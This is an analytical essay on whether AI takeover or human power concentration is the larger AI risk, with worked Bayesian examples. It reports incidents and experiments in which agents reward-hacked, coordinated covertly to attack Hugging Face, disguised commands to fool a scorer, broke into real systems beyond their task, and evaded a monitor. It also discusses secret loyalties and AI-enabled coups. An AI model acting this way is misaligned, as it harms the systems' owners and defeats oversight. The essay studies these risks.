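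OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. By then they had a method for working out the correct answer to any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way. (OpenAI had set up no such check.)

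Most of the attackers seem to have hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about the scoring, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. An AI model sorted the agents' reasons, and METR didn't have time to check its work in detail.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and carried on because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the same. A handful considered telling a human about the hacking, but none did. Some gave up their own chance of a good score to run experiments that could only help others. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents disguised some of their commands, apparently to test on a small scale a way to fool the scorer. They often tried to get round automated security checks, but METR found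 only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people.

Suppose, for illustration, that an incident this bad had a 60% chance of happening by now if takeover is a large danger, and a 30% chance if it is a small one. The second figure is as high as 30% because an agent trained to get high scores might cheat on an impossible task even if it wanted nothing but a high score. The incident is then twice as likely if takeover is a large danger, so it should make people more worried about takeover.

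The incident supports the takeover *weighting* much less. Takeover might not be the largest danger because it is small, or because power concentration is larger still. If power concentration is larger still, the incident was just as likely to happen, since the way agents behave in a hacking test doesn't depend on how ambitious presidents are. If the two explanations are equally probable, the incident had a 45% chance of happening with takeover *not* the largest danger. The likelihood ratio for the weighting is then 60 to 45, or about 1.3, where the ratio for takeover being a large danger was 2. (This assumes that takeover is a large danger whenever it is the largest.)

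Some people reject the whole description of machines escaping control. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering. She thinks OpenAI benefits when people believe its models have intentions, because the company then looks less responsible and its products more powerful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from a term for the failures that complicated systems tend to produce in ordinary use.

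Khlaaf is surely right that proper isolation would have prevented the attack. OpenAI is to blame for that failure, but the attack is still evidence of how an AI system can behave when it isn't properly isolated. Her description matters more for estimating how much of the risk from AI comes from takeover. If nobody could hold OpenAI to ordinary engineering standards, part of the danger comes from how much a few companies can do unchecked, and that danger would remain even if their AI systems were perfectly obedient.

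### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful program into a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

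In July, Anthropic described the three cases it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that description in September, after its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers had also shown single pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during its task. Like Worsnip's billionaire reading about tax, the model seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

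Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*. It found a second fault, *recklessness*, in models willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic looked at the same records twice and changed its account because it had done new experiments, which is some evidence that descriptions of AI behaviour can follow the facts.

Anthropic also looked for more serious problems in these four cases and found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it has given METR wide access to investigate for itself. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, mentions a separate case in which Anthropic's agents coordinated to press a software maintainer into accepting harmful code.

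These incidents were rare. The first three occurred in six runs, which Anthropic found among about 141,000 records of exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of roughly one run in 23,500. A later search of 481 million records found the fourth incident again and nothing else as bad. But that search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of misbehavior.

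We would expect to see reckless models along the way if takeover is the largest danger from AI, but also if human power grabs are, because a coup leader would want an AI that carries on with its orders and explains away signs of harm. Another of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this, the model attacked much less often. This is reassuring about takeover but less so about coups, because a model that respects authority might also respect that of a president who is ignoring the courts.

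So the likelihood ratio for the weighting is probably close to one here. It might be slightly below one, since hidden goals would have been evidence for takeover and Anthropic found none.

### How cheating spreads

Nobody planned these incidents, so they show what AI systems sometimes do when no researcher is trying to make them misbehave, but they are poor evidence about what caused the behavior. For example, over 90% of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, but we can't rerun that week without the board to see how many would have attacked alone.

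Researchers can answer that kind of question with experiments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An honest agent could hand in the correct code anyway or report the fault. The only way to pass was to write code that the instructions forbade.

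| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| No cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 agents | 2% |
| At least one cheating neighbour, in such a network | 44% |

Vaid kept the task the same and changed what the agents saw, so the table shows that seeing a cheat makes these agents more likely to cheat. When Vaid told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, without showing them a cheat, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 who weren't told this. Vaid favours the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. A second explanation is that the teammate's code shows them a method that works, which would help explain why some agents copied cheats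 that the reviewer had rejected.

Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Warnings from honest agents also reduced the spread of cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

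The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes another study, in which 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, 14% cheated and 62% never noticed the cheating. The Hugging Face attack therefore doesn't show that groups of agents always misbehave and never object.

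Vaid's percentages show how agents behaved under specific test conditions, so they aren't estimates of how often agents cheat at work. Vaid placed the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

The findings matter for takeover because a takeover would probably need many AI systems to act together. If each had to go wrong separately, a few bad ones would be easier to contain. But agents that copy whatever the record marks as accepted would also be easy for a person to corrupt. An official who wanted many AI systems to break the law might only have to show them that others had done so with approval. The results therefore make the dangers of AI takeover and human misuse both look somewhat worse, and there is no clear reason to think they affect one more than the other.

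The choice of experiment may favour one, though. Vaid works at Harvard Business School and based the predictions on psychologists' research into conformity, so the theory owes little to AI safety's founders. But safety researchers had already made it standard to test for reward hacking. Someone could keep the same design but replace the cheating teammate with a manager who orders agents to deceive the company's board. The results would bear on power concentration, and a reader who saw only experiments on cheating would miss them.

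### From misbehaviour to lasting control

An AI agent that cheats on a test is still far from taking over. To do that, AI systems would need to have aims that outlast a single task, avoid being stopped while they were still weak, and keep control once people fought back.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went some way towards the first of these. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to another agent with more time left, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents that sacrificed their own scores were serving the group's project instead of the task OpenAI had given them. But the project was to score well on a test, and nothing METR reported suggests the agents had plans for afterwards.

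The agents did much less to protect themselves. Many stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. But the agents had also been working on ways to change their own records, and such changes could have misled human investigators as well as a scorer. OpenAI says agents got further into its systems after 13 July, a period METR's investigation didn't cover.

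One of the investigators later wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover. She was describing a takeover in which agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, recruit newer models, and gain power as the company and then governments come to depend on them. She thinks agents will probably be able to do the first of these within months. But "halfway" is hard to interpret when the remaining steps include hiding from people who are looking for them and defeating governments. Someone who already expected a takeover will naturally see the incident as major progress toward one, while Khlaaf sees a company that failed to isolate its test.

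Better evidence could narrow this disagreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to ask after such events, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs taught them to behave this way. METR and OpenAI agreed on a scope for the Hugging Face investigation that left out both questions. The incident is weaker evidence for takeover than it looks if the agents would have stopped short of hurting anyone, or would have stopped once they had good marks, but much stronger if they would have done anything to help the group.

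METR also had too many records for people to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that supplied about 5% of the attackers. The investigators noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but couldn't rule that out.

It helps to decide in advance what would count as a serious loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* sets out a scale of warning levels, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental breakdown of the means of control, and applies it to the 2026 incidents. The title suggests that its writers expected such incidents, but readers who didn't can use the published scale to check whether each incident was given the right level.

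### The objection that the theory can't be tested

Before these incidents, critics could complain that almost no observations supported the case for expecting a takeover. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) made this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by saying that people tell them their work will destroy the world.

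Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems strange preferences that nobody chose, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that the book supports this claim with parables and a poor analogy. Evolution can change a brain only indirectly, through genes, which don't contain what an animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly, so what developers reward should better predict the preferences the system ends up with.

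They also object that the theory fits any observation. If an AI behaves badly, that confirms it has alien drives, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. By the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone. In an online appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares had pointed to real cases, such as models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated at coding. Barnett and colleagues answered that such behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien.

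The complaint about missing evidence is weaker now than it was in November 2025. The essay said that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, and gave reward hacking as an example. Eight months later, hundreds of agents attacked a company to try to cheat a scorer. By the essay's standard, a large and harmful loss of control over AI systems has become more plausible.

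Other parts of the objection are better supported. The agents gave in to peer pressure, made sacrifices for their group and worried about what the examiner wanted, all of which is recognisably human, and Vaid uses research on people to explain how the cheating spread. This counts against the claim that training produces minds unlike ours. It is only mildly comforting, though, since humans have seized power many times. One reader of the essay similarly pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

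The evidence is mixed on the essay's most practical argument, that developers make technology safe by releasing it, finding faults and correcting them. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That looks like progress, although the newer models always said first that they thought the situation was simulated. But Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

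None of this tests Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim that correction will stop working once an AI is strong enough to resist it. A defender of the book can say that we shouldn't expect the worst behaviour in today's systems. If that is right, today's bad behaviour can't be decisive evidence for the theory either. Anyone who became more worried after the attack on Hugging Face should have been ready to become less worried if the agents had reported the impossible tasks and stopped.

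Barnett and colleagues demanded precedents when arguing about how likely a takeover is. If we apply the same demand to takeover's share of the risk, the answer depends on which precedents we count. AI systems have cheated and broken into companies without being told to, but none has yet put a dictator in power. Someone who counted only precedents in AI behaviour would therefore give takeover most of the risk, but someone who also counted what humans have done with soldiers and secret police would not.

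### What coups and takeovers have in common

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build *secret loyalties* into AI systems, so that the systems pass every test but later act for one person. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

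A misaligned AI could use most of the same things. An army of machines would serve whoever controls it, including the machines themselves. Secret loyalties and secret goals are equally hard to find. Researchers have built models that hide their aims until they can act on them, which is evidence that both are possible. Skill at hacking is also useful for either purpose. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses the Hugging Face attack alongside other recent incidents, including one in which human hackers divided a campaign among several AI agents to get around the safeguards.

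This is why news of a more capable model often leaves the weighting unchanged. The person who put 10% on takeover, 3% on power concentration and 2% on misuse might read about the break-ins and double all three. The total would rise from 15% to 30%, but takeover's share would still be two thirds. In practice she may double only the takeover figure, because the agents were acting on their own when they showed how well they could hack. Takeover's share would then rise to 80% (20 points out of 25), because she treated a skill that anyone could use as if only the agents could use it.

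Alignment affects the two dangers differently. Davidson and colleagues argue that coups are a danger whether or not developers learn to align AI. If developers succeed, the systems may be loyal to one person. If they fail without realising it, a plotter may use systems that later seize power for themselves. But if AI systems are *obviously* misaligned, fewer people will dare to use them in a coup.

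So evidence of obvious misalignment could raise the takeover estimate and lower the one for power concentration. If the same person raised takeover from 10% to 15% and lowered power concentration from 3% to 2%, takeover's share would rise to 15 points out of 19, or 79%. If she instead saw strong evidence that AI systems reliably do what their controllers want, she might halve takeover to 5% and double power concentration to 6%. Takeover's share would then be 5 points out of 13, or 38%, and power concentration would be the largest danger.

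### Observations that would separate them

The table shows how some possible observations should change the two probabilities, if nothing else changes.

| Observation | AI takeover | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents get better at hacking | More likely | More likely |
| Armies replace soldiers with AI systems under one commander | More likely | More likely |
| Agents openly pursue aims that no person gave them | More likely | Less likely |
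| Agents hide such aims from people for months | Much more likely | Little change |
| Agents carry out any order from their controllers, even illegal ones | Less likely | More likely |
| Agents refuse illegal orders but otherwise do as people ask | Less likely | Less likely |
| Auditors find a model with a secret loyalty to its company's chief executive | Slightly more likely | Much more likely |
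| One government keeps the best models for itself | Little change | More likely |

A model with a secret loyalty is slight evidence for AI takeover because it shows that a hidden aim can survive testing. It is much stronger evidence about power concentration, since a person gave the model that aim.

The 2026 incidents fit the third row best, which gives the takeover weighting some support that doesn't depend on the founders. The support is modest because the aims in those incidents grew out of a task that people had set, and because a would-be dictator could reasonably expect the next model to behave better, an expectation that Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments would strengthen.

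Some evidence also comes close to the last row. In June, according to the legal publication Lawfare, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, and OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request. Officials who can decide who uses the best AI could keep it for themselves, or they could stop a dangerous model, which would make a takeover less likely. Either way, takeover's share of the risk should fall a little, even though export controls are not an AI safety incident.

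Reports of AI misbehaving are much easier to collect than evidence that people plan to misuse it. Anthropic could search 481 million records for signs that its models had accessed systems they shouldn't have. A company looking for early signs of a coup would have to search its own executives' requests to its models, and those executives would decide whether to publish the results.

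## How far to change an estimate

Suppose the AI safety researchers in the government adviser's survey name takeover as the largest danger from AI. The adviser knows their answer should count for less if the founders' worries shaped it, but he still has to put a number in his briefing.

Someone willing to guess at a few inputs can use probability theory to calculate how far to change an estimate. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo builds a model for moral intuitions that may be products of evolution, and the same method works for a community's forecast. The figures in the example below are illustrations, since nobody has measured them.

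### A worked example

Let T be the claim that takeover makes up the largest share of AI risk. Leaving the researchers' opinion aside, the adviser gives T a 40% chance, which is his *prior*.

If the researchers' answer tracks the facts, they name takeover with probability 0.9 when T is true and 0.2 when it is false. If the field's origins fix their answer, they name takeover with probability 0.9 either way. Let s be the chance that the answer is fixed. When T is false, the researchers then name takeover with probability 0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.9 × s, or 0.2 + 0.7s. Once they have named it, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of T as:

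(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ [0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.7s)]

It may be easier to imagine the adviser in 1,000 such situations. T is true in 400 of them, and the researchers name takeover in 360 of those. T is false in the other 600, and there the result depends on s:

- If s is 0, they wrongly name takeover in 120 situations. T is true in 360 of the 480 situations where they name it, or 75%.
- If s is 0.5, they wrongly name it in 60 of the 300 situations where they track the facts and 270 of the 300 where their answer is fixed. T is true in 360 out of 690, or about 52%.
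- If s is 1, they wrongly name it in 540, and T is true in 360 out of 900, or 40%.

So even if the adviser is certain that the survey would have given the same answer whatever the truth, he only returns to the estimate he held before seeing it. He has no reason to go lower, just as a stuck gas gauge is no reason to think the tank is empty. *Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2023) argues that debunking never involves more than this. On its account, a justification is debunked exactly when the believer learns that it is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false.

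The researchers' answer would lower the adviser's estimate below 40% only if they were more likely to name takeover when T is false than when it is true. If company executives who plan to seize power paid for research on takeover to keep attention off themselves, the researchers might name takeover with probability 0.5 when T is true and 0.9 when it is false. Their answer would then lower the adviser's estimate to 27%. Yeo calls such evidence anti-reliable. To show that something like this had happened, a critic would need more than the fact that the founders worried about machines.

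### What the answer reveals about the researchers

When s is 0.5, the correct estimate is 52%, which is lower than the simple average of 75% and 40% (57.5%) because the researchers' answer is also evidence about the researchers. Their answer was fixed in 450 of the 690 situations in which they name takeover, so the adviser should raise the chance that it was fixed from 50% to 65%. He should therefore give the 40% a weight of 65% and the 75% a weight of 35%.

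*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares several models in which a listener revises trust in a source and belief in its claim together. In one, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and the listener doesn't know which. The adviser's example is similar, except that his reliable researchers sometimes make mistakes and his unreliable ones nearly always give the same answer.

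People seem to reason in roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, asked 100 people how likely the British stock market was to crash within six months, then told them that an economist was certain it would. The participants then thought a crash was more likely but trusted the economist less, because a crash had seemed unlikely to them. Their trust recovered when two more economists agreed.

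How much someone should revise their estimate also depends on how much they already trusted the researchers. Suppose three readers share the adviser's prior, and all learn that s is 0.5. The first, who had assumed that the researchers track the facts, should go down from 75% to 52%. The second, who had already allowed for a 50% chance that the answer was fixed, should stay at 52%. The third, who had dismissed the survey completely, should go *up* from 40% to 52%. So only people who have trusted the field too much should lose confidence in the takeover weighting. Yeo adds that a debunker can conclude that confidence should fall by some amount, but not that it should fall below a threshold such as 50%.

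Critics tell two kinds of origin story, and they lower the estimate by different amounts. The first is that the researchers could easily have named another danger if different people had founded the field. This makes them less likely to name takeover when T is true. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the adviser's estimate falls from 75% to about 63%. The second is that the researchers would have named takeover whatever the facts were. If instead the probability that they name it when T is false rises by the same amount, from 0.2 to 0.6, his estimate falls to 50%. Yeo proves that a small rise in false alarms always lowers the estimate more than an equally small loss of correct answers, as long as the source was some evidence for the claim to begin with.

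### Adding evidence from elsewhere

Suppose a panel of engineers and scholars of dictatorship, none of whom learned about AI risk from the field, also names takeover. The panel is three times as likely to do this if T is true as if it is false, so the adviser multiplies the odds on T by three. When s is 0.5, the odds rise from 360:330 to 1,080:330, a probability of about 77%. He ends at 90% if s is 0 and at about 67% if s is 1.

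So he can discard the survey and still think T more likely than not. But a ratio of three is high. The illustrative figures for the break-in at Hugging Face gave a ratio of about 1.3 for the takeover weighting, which would raise the adviser's estimate only from 52% to 59%.

If the panel's members had learned about AI risk from the same institute as the researchers, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. Suppose that when the panel's answer tracks the facts, it names takeover with probability 0.9 if T is true and 0.3 if T is false. Suppose also that anything that stops the researchers' answer from tracking the facts does the same to the panel's, and that both then name takeover with probability 0.9 whether or not T is true. With s at 0.5, both name takeover in 324 of the 400 situations where T is true. Where T is false, both name it in 18 of the 300 situations in which they track the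 facts and 243 of the 300 in which they don't. T is therefore true in 324 of the 585 situations where both name takeover, or about 55%. The panel's agreement raises the probability of T by about 3 percentage points, whereas an independent panel's would have raised it by about 25.

| Chance that the answer is fixed (s) | Survey only | With an independent panel | With a panel of the same origin |
|---|---|---|---|
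| 0 | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 77% | 55% |
| 1 | 40% | 67% | 40% |

### Arguing about the inputs

The adviser could defend his prior by saying that AI catastrophe has three main causes, so each has a one in three chance of being the largest. He could say he then raised this slightly because misaligned AI would be hard to stop once it was in control. A critic could reply that the number three is arbitrary. If the adviser had listed coups, rule by companies, bioweapons and cyberattacks separately, he would have started from a lower probability.

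The prior matters as much as anything about where the estimates came from. With s at 0.5, a prior of 20% leads to 29%, and a prior of 60% leads to 71%. Yeo treats the prior as a starting point that both sides have to accept. A defender of the field who starts at 90%, or a critic who starts at 5%, has therefore assumed most of what was in dispute.

The adviser's prior may also reflect the influence he is trying to remove. If he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a student, the book may have affected his 40%, and discarding the survey won't change that. He would have to work out what he'd think if he hadn't read the book, or use the prior of somebody who knows what the three dangers are but hasn't read either side's arguments.

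Most of the researchers in the 2020 survey had changed their minds about Bostrom's best-known scenario, which is some evidence that s is below 1. But a critic could accept that these researchers change their minds about *how* a takeover would happen and still put s at 0.8 for T.

People who argue about s also have a stake in its value. A researcher who fears takeover will tend to estimate s too low, and a critic who resents the field will tend to estimate it too high. Christensen thinks that people who suspect that their estimate of their own bias is itself biased should become less confident, but has no rule for when to stop doubting such estimates.

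Even proof that s is 0 wouldn't establish the 75%, because researchers free of the founders' influence can still be bad at comparing dangers. If honest researchers knew so little about coups that they named takeover with probability 0.6 when T was false, their answer would leave the adviser at 50%, slightly below the 52% he gets from better-informed researchers whose answer has an even chance of being fixed.

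The example also assumes that s and T are independent. Merdes and colleagues think this is usually reasonable, since whether vaccines cause autism doesn't affect whether an acquaintance on social media is trustworthy. But AI safety researchers try to prevent the danger they study. If a thousand people went to work on takeover because of the founders' worries, and only a few dozen went to work on power concentration, takeover may have become less likely while power concentration got worse. The origin story would then be direct evidence against T, as well as a reason to distrust the survey. Yeo's model can include this by letting the story change the prior. The change should probably be small, perhaps from 40% to 38%, because nobody knows how much danger those thousand people have prevented.

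The adviser may not need to settle all of this. If his recommendation depends only on whether T is more likely than not, and he has the independent panel's answer, his estimate will be above 50% whatever s is. A lower prior could still change the recommendation, since a prior of 20% with s at 1 would leave him at about 43% even with the panel's answer.

### Shares and levels

A 52% chance that takeover is the largest danger is different from a 52% share of the total risk. A forecaster could be almost certain that takeover is the largest danger while giving it only 40% of the total, if two other causes had 30% each. To revise a share, the forecaster has to go back to the probabilities used to calculate it.

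Suppose a researcher gives takeover a 10% chance and all other AI catastrophes 4% in total, and treats them as mutually exclusive. She then comes to believe that the field's history has made takeover's share of the total risk too large. She can correct this by lowering the takeover figure or raising the other one.

| | Takeover | Other causes | Total | Takeover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 10% | 4% | 14% | 71% |
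| Takeover lowered | 6% | 4% | 10% | 60% |
| Other causes raised | 10% | 8% | 18% | 56% |

A more detailed history might favour one correction over the other, though the general charge against the field doesn't. If the founders made a weak case sound frightening, that is a reason to lower the takeover estimate. If they got takeover about right but drew attention away from dictators and terrorists, that is a reason to raise the estimate for other causes.

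She couldn't tell from neglect alone which way to move that figure, because a careful forecaster would already have allowed for dangers that nobody had studied. But psychologists have found that people don't allow for them enough. A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. In the experiments reported in *Fault trees*, people were "quite insensitive" to what the diagram left out. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes the same failure to move the missing causes' share into "all other problems". People who knew more about the subject moved more of it, but still not enough.

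If this researcher learned to think about AI risk from lists that left out rule by a small group, as the one in the 2020 survey did, she has good reason to raise her 4% estimate. But the experiments can't show that 8% is the right figure.

They also give some support to lowering the takeover figure, because people thought a branch more important when the diagram showed it as two branches, and the 2020 survey had three branches for misalignment. How far this affects the researcher's 10% depends on how she reached it. If she estimated takeover separately, by asking how AI systems might gain control and who could stop them, leaving coups off a list did not affect that figure. If she first decided that the total was 14% and then divided it up, she may have given takeover some of the probability that belonged to coups. Keeping the total at 14% and raising other causes to 8% would leave takeover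 with 6%, or 43% of the risk.

Evidence that makes takeover more likely can also reduce its share of the total risk. Bourget and Mendelovici illustrate how this can happen. Vera gets an A+ in Fred's class, which suggests that she is a good student, and good students usually get into a certain graduate programme. But Fred helps to choose who gets in and tends to block his best students, so her A+ is no reason to expect a place. Similarly, news that armies are replacing soldiers with AI might raise the researcher's figure for takeover from 10% to 12%. A higher figure usually means a larger share, but if the same news raises the figure for other causes from 4% to 8%, takeover's share falls from 71% to 60%.

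### Common mistakes

Some people treat undercutting as disproof. Madsen and colleagues also asked their participants whether Norway's salmon population would grow over the next five years. The average answer was 77%, and it rose to 81% after three biologists said they were certain that it would. The participants then had to imagine that all three had studied at the same school, known for sloppy teaching and outdated methods. Their average fell to 64%, well below where it had started. Some of them may have had another reason to doubt that the population would grow, but the biologists' poor schooling was not evidence that it wouldn't.

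The adviser could also easily correct twice for one bias. He might discount an institute's estimate because it hires only people who fear takeover, then discount it again when he learns that the institute adopted this policy because its director admired Yudkowsky. But if he already knows how the policy affects the estimate, the reason for the policy gives him no further reason to discount it. Yeo draws this point from the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill, who argues that the immediate causes of a belief make its more distant causes irrelevant to how reliable it is. The adviser could make a similar mistake in the arithmetic. After hearing the researchers' answer, he raised the chance that it was fixed from 50% to 65%. If he put the 65% back into the formula as s, he would get 48% instead of 52%, because he would have counted the same answer against the researchers twice.

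Another mistake is to count linked estimates as separate ones. Suppose three institutes all name takeover, each with a 50% chance that its answer is fixed. If those chances are independent, the institutes' agreement raises the adviser's estimate from 40% to 74%. If one shared origin fixes either all three answers or none, their agreement raises it only to 57%. The participants in the stock market experiment made some allowance for this. Their average estimate for a crash rose from 29% to 65% after three economists predicted one. It fell to 55% when they imagined that all three had gone to the same excellent school, and to 32% if the school was bad.

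Finally, people change an estimate without knowing which way the bias pushed it, which Vavova warns against. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes a review by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, who found that warning people about a bias removed it in some studies, while in others people corrected too little. A researcher who hears only that her field is biased might cut her takeover estimate from 10% to 6%. But if she had originally wanted to say 14%, and chose 10% to avoid sounding like a crank at government meetings, the cut takes her further from what she thinks the evidence supports. Until she knows more, she would do better to keep the 10% and give a wider range around it.
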